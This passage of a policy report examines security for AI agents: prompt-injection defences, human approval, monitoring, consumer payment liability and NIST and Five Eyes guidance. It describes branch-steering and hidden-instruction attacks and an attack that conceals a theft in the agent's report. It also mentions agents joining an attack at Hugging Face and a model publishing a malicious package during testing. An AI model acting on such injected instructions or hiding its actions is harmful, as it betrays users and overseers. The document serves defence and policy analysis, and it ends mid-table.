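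The protected agent was also vulnerable to an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. The attacker cannot add a step to the program but can influence which of its branches the agent takes. In one test, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The program included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on a site the attacker had chosen. Foerster and colleagues tried two defences that cross-checked what was on the screen, and versions of the attack got past both.

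Separation also relies on correct labels. If Maria pastes a stranger's text into her own request, CaMeL treats it as hers. The software that enforces the rules may also have faults. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems for agents, found that many had precisely defined rules but none came with a proof that it enforced them correctly.

Narisetty and colleagues point out that most of the evidence for these system-level designs comes from fixed attacks, the same kind of test that made filters look strong. They ran an adaptive attack against one such design, Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. Progent lowered the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The test was small, with one weak model and one handwritten type of attack. *AutoDojo* partly supports the result, because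 some system-level defences also protected against its adaptive attacks.

### Approval by a person

The simplest form of human oversight is an approval step. The scaffold pauses before a consequential action, shows it to an employee and continues only if the employee agrees. This can stop both injected and mistaken actions, including those that break no fixed rule, but it takes the employee's time and slows the agent down. If the shop handles 300 refunds a day and each check takes a minute, checking them all would take five hours.

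People also stop reading prompts that they see too often. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research to say that excessive notifications cause habituation and "security fatigue", and adds that many developers let coding agents act with little oversight. It gives no figure for how often people approve an agent's requests out of habit, so there is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Zhu and Wang list as a threat an attacker who deliberately floods reviewers with plausible requests until they approve without looking.

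Even an attentive person can only judge what the approval prompt shows. In an example from Doshi and colleagues, a calendar agent asks whether to move a work meeting that clashes with a private medical appointment. The user agrees to the new time, but the agent then sends colleagues a notice the user hasn't seen, which reveals what the appointment is for. For refunds, the approval screen should take the amount, card and order history directly from the shop's records, because the agent's summary may repeat an attacker's false claims.

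Doshi and colleagues propose asking people for approval less often. They sort actions into those the software blocks, requires, allows without asking, or allows only after a person confirms. The shop might block emails that contain another customer's address, require a receipt after every refund, allow refunds up to $50, and ask an employee about larger ones. If 15 refunds a day exceed $50, checking them takes 15 minutes. Attackers who learn of the threshold will ask for $49, so the shop still needs its daily limit. Doshi and colleagues checked their approach in a formal model but had not yet built it into a working agent.

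ServiceNow, Docusign, Intuit and Okta favoured human approval for consequential actions in their responses to NIST, according to the Technology Policy Institute's summary. Docusign's example was an agent that renews a $1 million contract without a checkpoint.

### Monitoring and undoing

In monitoring, a program or an employee checks the record of what the agent read, requested and did. If they find an unusual pattern, such as ten refunds in an hour when two are normal, they pause the agent. Monitoring can catch attacks that got past every other defence, but usually only after some of the harm has happened. It also requires the shop to store a great deal of customers' text. Partnership on AI, Splunk and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) all told NIST that standards for logging agents' activity are underdeveloped.

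After pausing the agent, the shop can try to reverse what the agent did. NIST asked in its request how far companies have got with "undoes, rollbacks, or negations" of unwanted actions. Some actions are easier to reverse than others. If the database keeps earlier versions, an employee can restore an order's status in seconds. The shop may need the customer's cooperation to recover a refund. Nobody can take back an email once the recipient has read it. The gym assistant in Australia could cancel a stranger's booking but not restore it.

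*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) treats deleting, overwriting, sending and publishing as potentially irreversible. The software can ask for confirmation before such actions and keeps a record for replaying what happened. Jin, Jiao and Tong present it as a design, without formal guarantees of safety. If an agent sends a customer's address to a stranger, a replay helps a shop find the cause but cannot undo the disclosure.

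Delaying some irreversible actions leaves time to cancel them. The shop could hold each refund and outgoing email for an hour, during which an employee or a monitoring program could cancel it. Customers would wait a little longer. The delay is useful only if someone is watching, so the shop might need a longer one to stop an overnight attack.

### Must one rule sit outside the model?

The Technology Policy Institute reports that Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike all argued to NIST that agents need at least one deterministic layer of enforcement outside the model, meaning one that always gives the same answer to the same request. The measurements support their argument, since persistent attackers beat most defences that depend on a model's judgement. A deterministic control, such as a payment provider's refund limit, holds however often they try.

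The software industry group BSA told NIST that agents' unpredictable behaviour makes them hard to control with rule-based security, and that their switching between tools makes fixed policies difficult to enforce, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Companies use agents largely because nobody can write down in advance what every task will need. Some researchers who favour strict designs openly accept that these designs limit what agents can do. A 2025 paper on design patterns for agents, quoted by Willison, says that its patterns constrain agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks".

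Some rules reduce an agent's usefulness more than others. A program written in advance, as in CaMeL, restricts every step the agent takes, and the tests above show losses of 7 to more than 20 percentage points on tasks with well-defined tools, and larger losses for agents that operate a screen. A refund limit restricts only one value in one tool. The shop's agent can't issue the occasional refund over $100, but an employee can handle those. BSA's objection is therefore a reason not to apply strict rules to everything an agent does, but hardly a reason to reject the request for at least one.

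Fixed rules also leave much undecided. The refund limit does not establish whether a parcel really arrived broken, so the agent or an employee still has to judge. The industry group CCIA (2026) told NIST that agents need both deterministic measures and defences based on reasoning. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) proposes passing every request through a gateway outside the agent, which applies fixed rules to the clear-cut cases and sends only the ambiguous ones to a slower, more expensive check of context and purpose. The shop's gateway would refuse a $400 refund immediately and check a $60 one against the customer's history. An attacker could still fool the second check, but would gain at most $100 each time.

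## Effects on public safety and consumer trust

An agent's failures can affect people outside the company that runs it. In its January request, NIST wrote that unchecked security risks in agents "may impact public safety, undermine consumer confidence, and curb adoption". The evidence for these claims is uneven. Agents have broken into companies' systems, but physical harm is still only predicted. Consumers can lose money under payment rules that predate agents, but there is little evidence that this has changed how they feel about agents. The clearest signs of slower adoption come from banks.

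### How an agent's error could become physical

An agent can injure someone only if a machine or a person acts on its output. Suppose an electricity company uses an agent to update the computers that control its substations. The agent misreads a supplier's notes, or follows an instruction hidden in them, and changes a safety setting. The control computer accepts the change because the agent's credential is valid, and a district loses power. An engineer who had to approve such changes could prevent the outage, and so could protective equipment that the agent cannot access.

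The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Under that advice, a power company could use an agent to draft maintenance reports but not to change settings at a substation.

In health services, much of the danger comes from wrong records and delays. A hospital agent that files test results could put one patient's result in another's record, and a doctor who relies on it might prescribe the wrong drug. The joint guidance also describes "sponge attacks", in which an attacker uses up computing power, memory or calls to outside services until the system has no capacity left. Such an attack could delay urgent test results at a hospital.

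A group of agents can also fail without anyone planning it. In one scenario from the joint guidance, a small flaw makes closely linked agents keep replanning and passing vague subtasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false results, which others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious or badly configured tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system. Testing each agent separately would probably not reveal the failure, because it comes from the connections between them.

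Harm could spread furthest through shared software. If an agent can publish updates to a widely used program, one bad version reaches everyone who installs it, including hospitals and power companies that have no agents of their own. This happened on a small scale when Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package during a test.

### What has happened and what is projected

| Harm | Evidence by late 2026 |
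|---|---|
| Break-ins at other companies | Happened, at Hugging Face and during Anthropic's tests |
| A stranger losing a service | Happened, in the Australian gym case |
| Fraudulent payments through a procurement agent | A scenario in the joint guidance |
| Disruption of power or health services | A projection from the access agents could have |
| Catastrophic harm through weapons | A possible future risk, according to NIST |

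None of the real incidents in the table is known to have injured anyone or cut off an essential service. This is only mildly reassuring, because agents may not yet control much physical equipment, and someone investigating a power cut might find a valid command without realising that an agent had sent it.

The most severe risk NIST mentions is catastrophic harm from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It covers this in one sentence and doesn't describe how a security flaw in an agent would lead to such a weapon or how likely that is. Someone who hijacks the refund agent gets a payment key, which would be of little use in making a weapon. The concern makes more sense for an agent with access to dangerous research or laboratory equipment, where the risk depends as much on what the agent can access as on how easily an attacker can hijack it.

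### Why 99.9% can be too low

Suppose an office agent and a power grid agent both get 99.9% of their actions right. The office agent sorts 200 emails a day, so it makes a mistake about once every five days, and an employee moves the email to the right folder. The grid agent makes 1,000 changes a day, so it makes about 365 mistakes a year. If only one mistake in 100 causes a blackout, the expected number of blackouts per year is

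365,000 actions × 0.001 × 0.01 = 3.65.

To bring that down to one blackout every ten years, the error rate would have to fall to 0.1 ÷ (365,000 × 0.01), or about one mistake in 36,500 actions. The grid agent would need to be right 99.997% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true error rate was that low, the company would need about 110,000 trials in a row without a mistake.

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it treats mistakes as isolated. Grid operators usually plan for the grid to survive the loss of any one large component. But if the same model ran at many substations, one misleading document could cause the same mistake at all of them on the same evening. An attacker could also wait for the coldest night of the year, whereas random errors mostly fall on ordinary days.

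### How consumers are harmed

Consumers can lose personal data through agents they have never heard of. The records stolen in the Salesloft breach, for example, included details of people who had not chosen the company's chatbot and had no way to disconnect it.

There is less evidence of unwanted payments. According to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026), the news site Axios reported in October 2026 that some agents inside bank accounts had tried to take actions that seemed independent of their users' instructions. A person familiar with the matter said that Morgan Stanley, which blocks outside agents, had not seen any rogue ones. Beliūnas (2026) wrote in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* that the most alarming claims in the Axios report remained unverified.

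Someone else's agent harmed the person who lost a place in the Australian gym class. That person had never agreed to the agent's terms, had no settings to change, and saw only that their booking had disappeared.

An agent can also work against its user without any security failure. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer and competition law, has examined this risk. A summary by the law firm HSF Kramer, *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026), warns that personalised help may turn into manipulation, bias, lock-in and loss of agency. For example, a shopping agent might favour sellers that pay its maker, which better defences against prompt injection would not prevent.

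### Who pays for an unintended payment in the US

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rule, Regulation E, cover debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. Separate rules cover credit cards. Under the definition quoted in Bits about Money's *One Regulation E, Two Very Different Regimes*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

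The bank bears most of the loss from an unauthorised transfer. A consumer who reports a stolen card within two business days of learning of the theft normally loses no more than $50. Under eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, the consumer owes nothing unless the bank had made certain disclosures. These protections do not cover authorised transfers.

A payment by an agent will usually count as authorised. The law presumes this if the consumer gave the agent credentials to make payments, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended, according to a law firm's analysis, Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). Suppose Sam gives an agent the password to a bank account and asks it to buy headphones for under $100. The outcome would depend on what went wrong:

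| What happens | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The agent misjudges and buys a $300 pair | Sam, unless the seller or the agent's maker pays |
| A thief steals the password from the agent's maker and sends money | Mostly the bank |
| Sam tells the bank that the agent's access has ended, but the bank accepts another payment from it | The bank |
| Hidden text on a web page gets the agent to pay a stranger | Unclear |

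The second row follows from the *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* of the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, which treats person-to-person transfers made with stolen or fraudulently obtained credentials as unauthorised. The last row is harder because the fraudster never has Sam's password. Sam willingly gave it to the agent, which then used it on the fraudster's behalf. The bank could argue that Sam had authorised the agent, and Sam could argue that nobody had authorised the fraudster to start a transfer.

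Lawyers and banks disagree about how much of the law is settled. Goodwin thinks the legal position between a customer and a bank is largely clear, and sees more risk in disputes between the customer and the company that runs the agent. *New Reg E Liability* (Lande, 2026) warns that agents could dramatically increase banks' liability. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), a US trade group for retail banks, reported after a symposium that existing protections have "an uncertain application to agentic payments". The industry it represents would bear some of the losses. Goodwin's reading seems stronger when an agent merely overspends, because the presumption depends on Sam having handed over the password. Goodwin's reading settles much less when an attacker has hijacked the agent.

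Banks are also changing their terms. Beliūnas reported that Wells Fargo would treat an agent's actions as the customer's own from 24 November 2026. A bank's terms cannot remove consumers' rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so the change would matter most where the law is unclear.

### UK and EU rules, and the card networks

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank generally has to refund a payment that the customer did not consent to, but a customer who was grossly negligent with a password can lose that protection. EU payment law uses much the same test. The test is difficult to apply to an AI agent's purchases because the customer may have consented to a purchase but not to the price the agent paid.

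The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, has asked firms to decide in advance how to deal with AI agents. In November 2026, it published *Our approach to Agentic AI* for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), firms should consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liabilities would follow. They should also establish whether they are dealing with an agent, what its user has allowed it to do, and how that user can get help if something goes wrong.

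In the EU, a proposed Digital Fairness Act would add rules for consumer contracts that AI agents make. Chargeflow, a company that handles payment disputes for online sellers, reports that the proposal of 11 November 2026 would require disclosure of conflicts of interest and settings that let consumers control their agents. Fines could reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and Council have yet to consider the proposal.

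The card networks have concentrated on controlling what an agent can spend. Visa and Mastercard both announced schemes in April 2025 that give an agent a token in place of the card number. If Sam's token allowed one purchase of up to $100, the $300 payment would fail and there would be no loss to dispute. On 24 October 2026, Visa added duties for companies that run agent platforms, but Chargeflow found no separate rules for disputes over agents' purchases. A cardholder whose agent buys the wrong item within its limit therefore has to dispute the purchase under rules written for purchases by people.

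### What consumer regulators ask of companies

The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) covers agents that businesses use to deal with customers, such as a shop's refund agent. Under this guidance, a business is responsible for what an agent does, just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer protection law can face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

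The CMA uses refunds as an example. A UK shop would have to set up its agent to respect customers' legal rights, such as the right to return faulty goods, and any longer returns period in the shop's own terms. Someone with suitable experience should regularly read the agent's exchanges with customers. If the agent keeps rejecting valid claims, the shop should quickly change the agent's instructions or workflow, especially if many customers or vulnerable people are affected. The shop should also tell customers that they are dealing with AI if that might affect their decisions.

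These duties can conflict with security. A shop that sets its agent to treat every unusual email as suspicious will stop more injections but also refuse more customers who are owed a refund. According to the CMA's advice, the shop is responsible for those refusals. An employee who reviews rejected claims could correct wrongful refusals and spot attempted attacks.

Personal agents, which work for the consumer, have drawn attention more recently. The CMA, the FCA and the UK's data protection and communications regulators work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). In October, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) set out how existing law applies to these agents. On 16 November, the four regulators wrote to ministers about what they expect from firms that launch personal agents (DRCF, 2026). Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes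 the regulators' complaint that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open".

Loosemore also criticises the UK government for having no published position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. Mistakes may be harder to correct there than in a shop. If an agent buys the wrong headphones, the customer can return them, but a wrong answer on a benefits claim could leave someone without income until officials correct it.

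### Distrust and actual use

Survey evidence about agents is limited. In November 2026, TechRadar's *‘You could be responsible for what your AI does’* reported that one in seven people in Britain feared an agent could get them into legal trouble. Many would blame the agent's designer and were unwilling to accept responsibility themselves. The figure does not measure how many people fear theft or leaks, and people unworried about legal trouble might still refuse to give an agent a bank password.

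Few people seem to use outside agents for banking. According to Dunya News, Richard Wurster, chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, said in October that Schwab blocked "not many" agents each day because people "aren't using it in that way in their financial life". His statement covers only the agents Schwab detected, and it is hard to tell whether customers distrust agents, have no use for them or expect the brokerage to block them.

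Using an agent does not prove that a consumer trusts it either. A customer who distrusts AI still has to deal with a shop's refund agent if it answers the shop's only email address. The CMA expects distrust to reduce use, and one of its officials, Karen Croxson, said in the DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI* that agents would bring benefits only if consumers trusted them to act in their interests. This is most likely to be true of agents that people choose for themselves.

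### Banks that refuse agents

There is better evidence that security concerns are holding back adoption by companies. Beliūnas reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citi, Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley and Schwab have restricted outside agents since mid-October 2026. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called letting in any outside agent "just too risky" for the bank and its clients. Customers cannot use an agent at a bank that blocks it, even if they trust the agent.

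The banks also have commercial motives. Wurster said that Schwab wanted control over "authentication and the experience", and Beliūnas reports that large banks are building their own agents and negotiating to sell access to others. Blocking rivals' agents would help with both. The blocks therefore show that adoption has slowed in one industry, but not how much of the slowdown is due to security.

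Albu reports that the FCA sees financial firms moving from experiments with agents to real use. NIST presents slower adoption as a drawback because it expects agents to make the US economy more competitive. This is only partly right, because a bank prevents a loss when it waits for better controls on an agent that would expose customers' accounts to theft.

### When trust is justified

Trust is a willingness to rely on something. It is justified if there is good evidence that the thing will perform as expected, including under attack. People may trust an agent without such evidence or reject one despite it. For example, a shop may trust an agent because it writes polite emails, which are not evidence of security, while a cautious customer may reject an agent even though they could never lose more than $20 through its payment token.

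Personal experience with an agent is a poor guide to its safety. If Sam's agent has made 200 purchases without a problem, its error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence, even if every purchase carried the same risk. The record is even weaker evidence about attacks, since perhaps none of the 200 web pages contained a hidden instruction. If an attack stole money and also kept the agent from mentioning the theft in its final message, Sam would keep trusting the agent until the bank statement arrived.

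Higher consumer confidence alone is a bad target for regulators, because an advertising campaign could raise it without making any agent safer. Public reports of incidents may lower it, even though they give people the information they need to decide which agents deserve trust.

### Why buyers may reward neglect

A shop choosing between two AI agents to handle refunds can compare their prices and test how well they answer emails, but it cannot easily tell which one would resist an attack. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to describe the consequences of such hidden differences.

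Suppose a secure agent costs its maker $30 a month to provide and an insecure one $20. The secure agent is worth $40 a month to a shop and the insecure one $22, because the shop can expect to lose $18 more to attacks. If shops could tell them apart, they would prefer the secure agent, which creates $10 of value above its cost, compared with $2 for the other.

If shops cannot tell secure agents from insecure ones, and half the agents on sale are secure, they will pay at most the average value of $31. At that price, a secure agent earns its maker $1 a month per customer and an insecure one earns $11, so makers gain by cutting security. Once fewer than about 44% of agents are secure, the average value falls below $30, and makers of secure agents lose money and leave the market. Shops are left with insecure agents, although they would have paid for secure ones.

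In real markets, developers such as Anthropic publish prompt injection test results, large customers run their own tests, and a maker can lose business after a well-publicised breach. But published results from different tests are hard to compare, and a small shop cannot afford its own testers. An attack damages a maker's reputation only if victims notice it and trace it to the right product.

### When a label would help

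A label or certificate could let makers prove that their agents are secure. If it added $5 a month to the cost, the maker of a secure agent could charge up to $40 and still earn $5. This works only if insecure agents fail the test. If they could also get the label for $5, their makers would earn $15, and the label would make the problem worse by persuading shops to pay for security they were not getting.

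A security label for an AI agent is therefore less important than the test behind it. Testers would have to adapt their attacks to each product and test the whole system, including the agent's credentials. The certificate would have to expire when the maker changed the model. Some useful facts are easier to certify, such as whether software outside the model enforces a refund limit and how soon a stolen access token expires.

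Even a perfect label would not protect people who have no say in the purchase. Suppose better security prevents $18 a month in losses, of which $4 would have fallen on the shop and $14 on customers whose addresses leaked. A shop that could see the difference clearly would still have no reason to pay $10 more for the secure agent unless it had to compensate those customers or expected them to find out and shop elsewhere.

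## What the main voluntary guidance asks for

A security label for agents would need agreed requirements that testers could check. Several governments and private bodies have published guidance that might supply them. They recommend largely the same main precautions, such as giving each agent its own narrow permissions, but few of the documents are precise enough for an outsider to tell whether a company has complied. NIST's most detailed work on agents is still unfinished.

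### How NIST builds its guidance

NIST is not a regulator, and it normally consults before it writes guidance. It published its request for information on 8 January 2026 and took comments until 9 March. In May it published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), numbered AI 800-5. The report summarizes what the commenters wanted and does not include guidance for companies on securing agents.

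NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) began in February, while the comment period was still open. It has three parts. NIST looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines that industry can develop into formal ones. It works with the National Science Foundation to support open protocols that let agents from different makers work together. It also pays for research on agent identity and on security tests, partly so that customers can compare products. The initiative adds no requirements of its own, and security is only one of its aims. Another is "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

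Counts of the comments on the January request differ widely because they measure different things. Cybersecurity Dive reported after the deadline that the public docket showed submissions from more than 930 organisations and individuals, which is the better measure of how many people responded. The Technology Policy Institute counted "over 80 substantive comments", which is a better measure of how many responses a reader would learn much from, although it did not explain what made a comment substantive.

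### What commenters agreed on

According to Riggs and colleagues, commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that these threats are holding back adoption. They also agreed that the basic principles of cyber security still apply to agents but need adapting.

The most common request was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of creating a new one for agents. The Technology Policy Institute lists Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and the research centre CSET among those who asked for this. A bank that already organises its security around NIST's documents could then cover agents in its existing programme instead of starting a second one. Two banking associations told NIST that such guidance would also help their members meet their existing legal duties.

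Many commenters wanted each agent to have its own identity, including some companies that would profit from it. Okta, which sells identity software, asked for agents to be "first-class digital identities", and GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed an agent naming system tied to them. The idea may still be sound, since the OpenID Foundation and Booth at NIST have been working on the same problem, but the number of companies in favour is weak evidence for any particular design.

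Several requests concerned measurement. Google asked for benchmarks made for agents. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network wanted a shared database of AI vulnerabilities, similar to the one security staff use for flaws in ordinary software. Commenters from Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs systems that are reliable 99.9% to 99.999% of the time. The power grid agent in the earlier calculation would cause a blackout every few months at 99.9% (one mistake in 1,000 actions) and every few decades at 99.999% (one in 100,000).

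### How prescriptive to be

The main disagreement was over how detailed guidance should be and how firmly it should steer companies. Trade associations wanted it to stay voluntary and flexible. CCIA warned NIST that "overly prescriptive or blanket regulatory approaches" could hold back useful agents without making anyone much safer. TechNet, another technology industry group, feared that early mandates would lock in today's methods before anyone knew which ones worked best.

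TechNet took aviation as its example, where regulators set the result an aircraft must achieve and leave the design to its maker. The comparison supports flexible rules but not voluntary ones, because airlines must comply with aviation safety requirements. A similar requirement for agents, such as "no output of the model can cause a refund above $100", could address TechNet's concern because it is easy to test and would remain valid if the shop replaced its model, scaffold or payment provider.

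Other commenters wanted NIST to standardise more. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* argues that training models to refuse dangerous requests is not enough, and that access to the most powerful hacking capabilities should depend on who is asking. AI companies already run programmes that work this way, but each has its own unclear criteria, and approval from one company does not carry over to another. The foundation asked NIST to develop a common system for establishing who qualifies.

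Waiting also has drawbacks. Without mature frameworks, the likely result is that adoption "either stalls under excessive caution or advances unchecked until a serious breach", according to *Agent Security RFI* from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. The banks that block outside agents fit the first outcome.

Commenters also disagreed over how guidance should account for company size. ACT, which represents app developers, asked NIST not to assume that every company has the resources of the largest cloud providers. Guidance that required a team of testers and a monitoring centre would be reasonable for Amazon, but a small company would have to ignore it or give up its agent.

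### Control overlays for agents

NIST's most practical project for agents adapts its catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53. Each control is a numbered safeguard with a description, such as AC-06 (least privilege) or AU-02 (event logging). Many organisations already use the catalogue and have staff who know how to assess its controls.

A control overlay is a selection of these controls adapted to one kind of system. An overlay can add or reword controls, explain how they apply, or set values that the catalogue leaves open, such as how long a session may last. *COSAiS Use Cases*, from NIST's Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems project, describes overlays for agents working alone and in groups, and for generative AI, predictive AI and AI developers. NIST renamed the project COSIS in October 2026, after the change from "AI" to "SI".

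An outline that NIST (2026) issued in January shows how it builds an overlay:

1. It takes a list of known attacks on machine learning and matches each attack with controls that would prevent or limit it.
2. It marks the controls that an organisation should already have in place.
3. It adapts the remaining controls to the type of AI and the job it does.

The outline covers predictive AI, which estimates things such as when a machine will break down. Its least-privilege control calls for an organisation to work out the minimum access rights for its users, services and models. An overlay for agents might apply the same control to the shop by recommending one key for reading orders and another for refunds. This would be more useful than general advice to limit access, because an assessor could ask to see the two keys.

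However, the method starts from attacks, so it can miss cases like Andrew's, where nobody attacked the gym's booking system through his assistant. If NIST builds the agent overlay the same way, it may cover little about uninstructed actions unless NIST adds them separately. Some controls chosen against attackers would still help, since an access key without permission to delete other people's bookings prevents a misguided agent from deleting them as well as a hijacked one.

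The outline also assumes that the organisation already runs a security programme and has put in place NIST's standard set of controls for systems where a breach could do serious harm. A federal agency or a bank may meet that condition, but the shop probably doesn't and would first have to do a great deal of work unrelated to AI. The overlays are voluntary, and NIST invites companies to adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

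The overlays are late. NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in its 2026 financial year, which began in October 2025. In January it moved the target for the first two volumes to the third quarter, which ended in June 2026. On 20 October, the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed only the original concept paper and the January outline. The volume on agents, NISTIR 8605D, comes last in the planned order.

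### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST is also adapting its Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide that organises security work under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The framework describes results, such as knowing which systems a company has, and lets the company choose its controls. A profile ranks those results for a particular setting. The Cyber AI Profile would help the shop decide what to work on first, and an overlay would then help it choose the controls.

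*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) divides the subject into three areas. "Secure" covers protecting a company's own AI systems, "Defend" covers using AI for cyber defence, and "Thwart" covers resisting attackers who use AI. Security for the refund agent falls mainly under "Secure". The shop would also need "Thwart" if criminals used AI to write their malicious emails.

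The December 2025 text is a preliminary draft, which NIST planned to follow with a formal public draft in 2026, according to ExecutiveGov. NIST took comments until 30 January and held three working sessions in April and May. In mid-November, the project page, by then renamed *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

NIST's work that bears on agents therefore stood as follows in late 2026:

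| Document | Status | Use to a company that runs an agent |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-5, summary of comments | Published in May 2026 | Background only |
| Practices for control incidents, with NSA and CISA | Published in October 2026 | Mainly for those who train and test agents |
| Cyber AI Profile, IR 8596 | Preliminary draft | Helps to set priorities |
| SP 2400-102, terms for attacks | Draft, open for comment until 18 December | Shared vocabulary |
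| Overlay method and predictive AI, NISTIR 8605 and 8605A | Outline only | Shows what an agent overlay may look like |
| Overlays for generative AI and for developers, 8605B and 8605C | Promised | None yet |
| Overlay for agents, 8605D | Promised, with the whole series due in final form in 2027 if resources allow | None yet |
| Demonstration of agent identity | In planning | None yet |

A company that wanted detailed American advice on running an agent could get it sooner from the guidance that US agencies wrote with foreign partners.

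### The joint guidance of May 2026

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners come from five countries that share intelligence under an arrangement known as the Five Eyes. CISA and NSA took part for the United States. The joint guidance is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry, and it marks which sections concern those who develop agents, sell them or run them. It sorts the risks into five categories:

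| Category | What can go wrong | A recommended practice |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or a thief takes over its identity | Issue credentials for high-impact actions only at the moment of use |
| Design and configuration | A weak set-up lets an old permission or an unvetted component cause harm | Check authorisation for every request |
| Behaviour | An agent misreads its goal, deceives people or obeys an attacker | Write explicit "do-not-do" rules and enforce hard limits |
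| Structural | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | Keep high-risk agents in separate environments |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish which component caused an action | Record the tools an agent used and the information it retrieved |

The accountability category covers the difficulty of tracing an error to its source, which better permissions don't solve. In the guidance's example, several agents work together to approve payments, and one payment is wrong. One agent planned the task, another fetched the data and a third carried it out. Each did its limited job, and the logs are in different places. The guidance warns that agents' records can be huge, repetitive and loosely structured, so recording everything helps only up to a point.

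Some of the advice is specific enough to act on. The guidance says the organisation, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval, and that no agent should be able to change its own permissions. A person should review any request to delete logs before it is carried out, which would have saved the firewall logs in the guidance's scenario about the update agent. The agencies also want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity, recorded in a register, and want other systems to refuse any agent that is not on it.

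Other advice is weaker than it looks. The agencies recommend that several agents approve actions of moderate importance, with a person added only when the stakes are high. But agents that run on the same model may well make the same mistake or follow the same injected instructions. At Hugging Face, most of the agents already on the message board joined the attack when others proposed it. The agencies also recommend prompt injection filters. Adaptive attacks have beaten most of these filters, though the agencies claim only that controls on input can "partially mitigate" common risks.

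The guidance contains more than 100 recommended practices and does not rank them. A large bank could divide them among its teams, but the owner of a small shop would have to guess which five matter most. For the refund agent, limiting the payment key and giving the agent a separate identity would probably prevent more harm than another listed practice, cryptographic proof that the agent is running unmodified code.

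Nobody certifies that a company has followed the guidance. An assessor could easily check some things, such as whether an agent can write to its own logs. Other recommendations, such as "robust input validation", are worded loosely enough that a company could decide its existing practices already meet them.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the co-authors, followed up in August with its own advice to isolate agents, supervise them and tightly control their access (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

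### Can companies keep agents to low-risk tasks?

The agencies' most restrictive advice is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". This limits the damage a failure can do, since nobody can yet guarantee that an agent will resist injection or stay within its task. The agencies also tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until standards and testing methods mature.

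Actual use has already gone beyond this. The guidance opens by noting that agents support "mission-critical capabilities" in defence and critical infrastructure. Members of the OpenID Foundation know of insurers whose agents decide claims. Cybersecurity Dive reports that banks increasingly want agents to handle exchanges of assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, has written a framework for examiners that counts payments and credit decisions among the "normal-course business activities" in which banks may use AI. The framework (OCC, 2026) covers AI in general, including agents, and sorts uses into risk tiers but does not advise banks to avoid the higher ones.

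These examples show that organisations use agents for sensitive work, but not how often. They also don't show that the advice is wrong, since organisations may ignore good advice. But the advice offers little help to readers who have already set it aside. The agencies seem aware of this, because they also explain how to control "high stakes actions" that an organisation following the advice would never give to an agent.

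Even the refund agent might fail the test, since it handles money, names and home addresses. The guidance does not define "low-risk" or "non-sensitive", but it recommends classifying an agent's actions by their impact, their likelihood and whether someone can reverse them, which is a more practical way to apply the advice. The shop could let its agent look up orders, draft replies and issue small refunds within a fixed limit, and leave larger refunds to an employee. The limit would keep the worst-case loss from refunds known and affordable, but it would not limit the harm from leaking customers' addresses.

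A power company could less easily apply this reasoning to a substation, where the worst single action may cause a blackout. Limiting the number of actions would not make that outcome acceptable, so the original advice is more convincing for such systems than for the shop.

### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Its older list for language models covered agents only in part. The new list names ten ways in which an agent can go wrong and suggests defences for each. The examples on the right apply them to the shop:

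| Risk on the OWASP list | How it might affect the refund agent |
|---|---|
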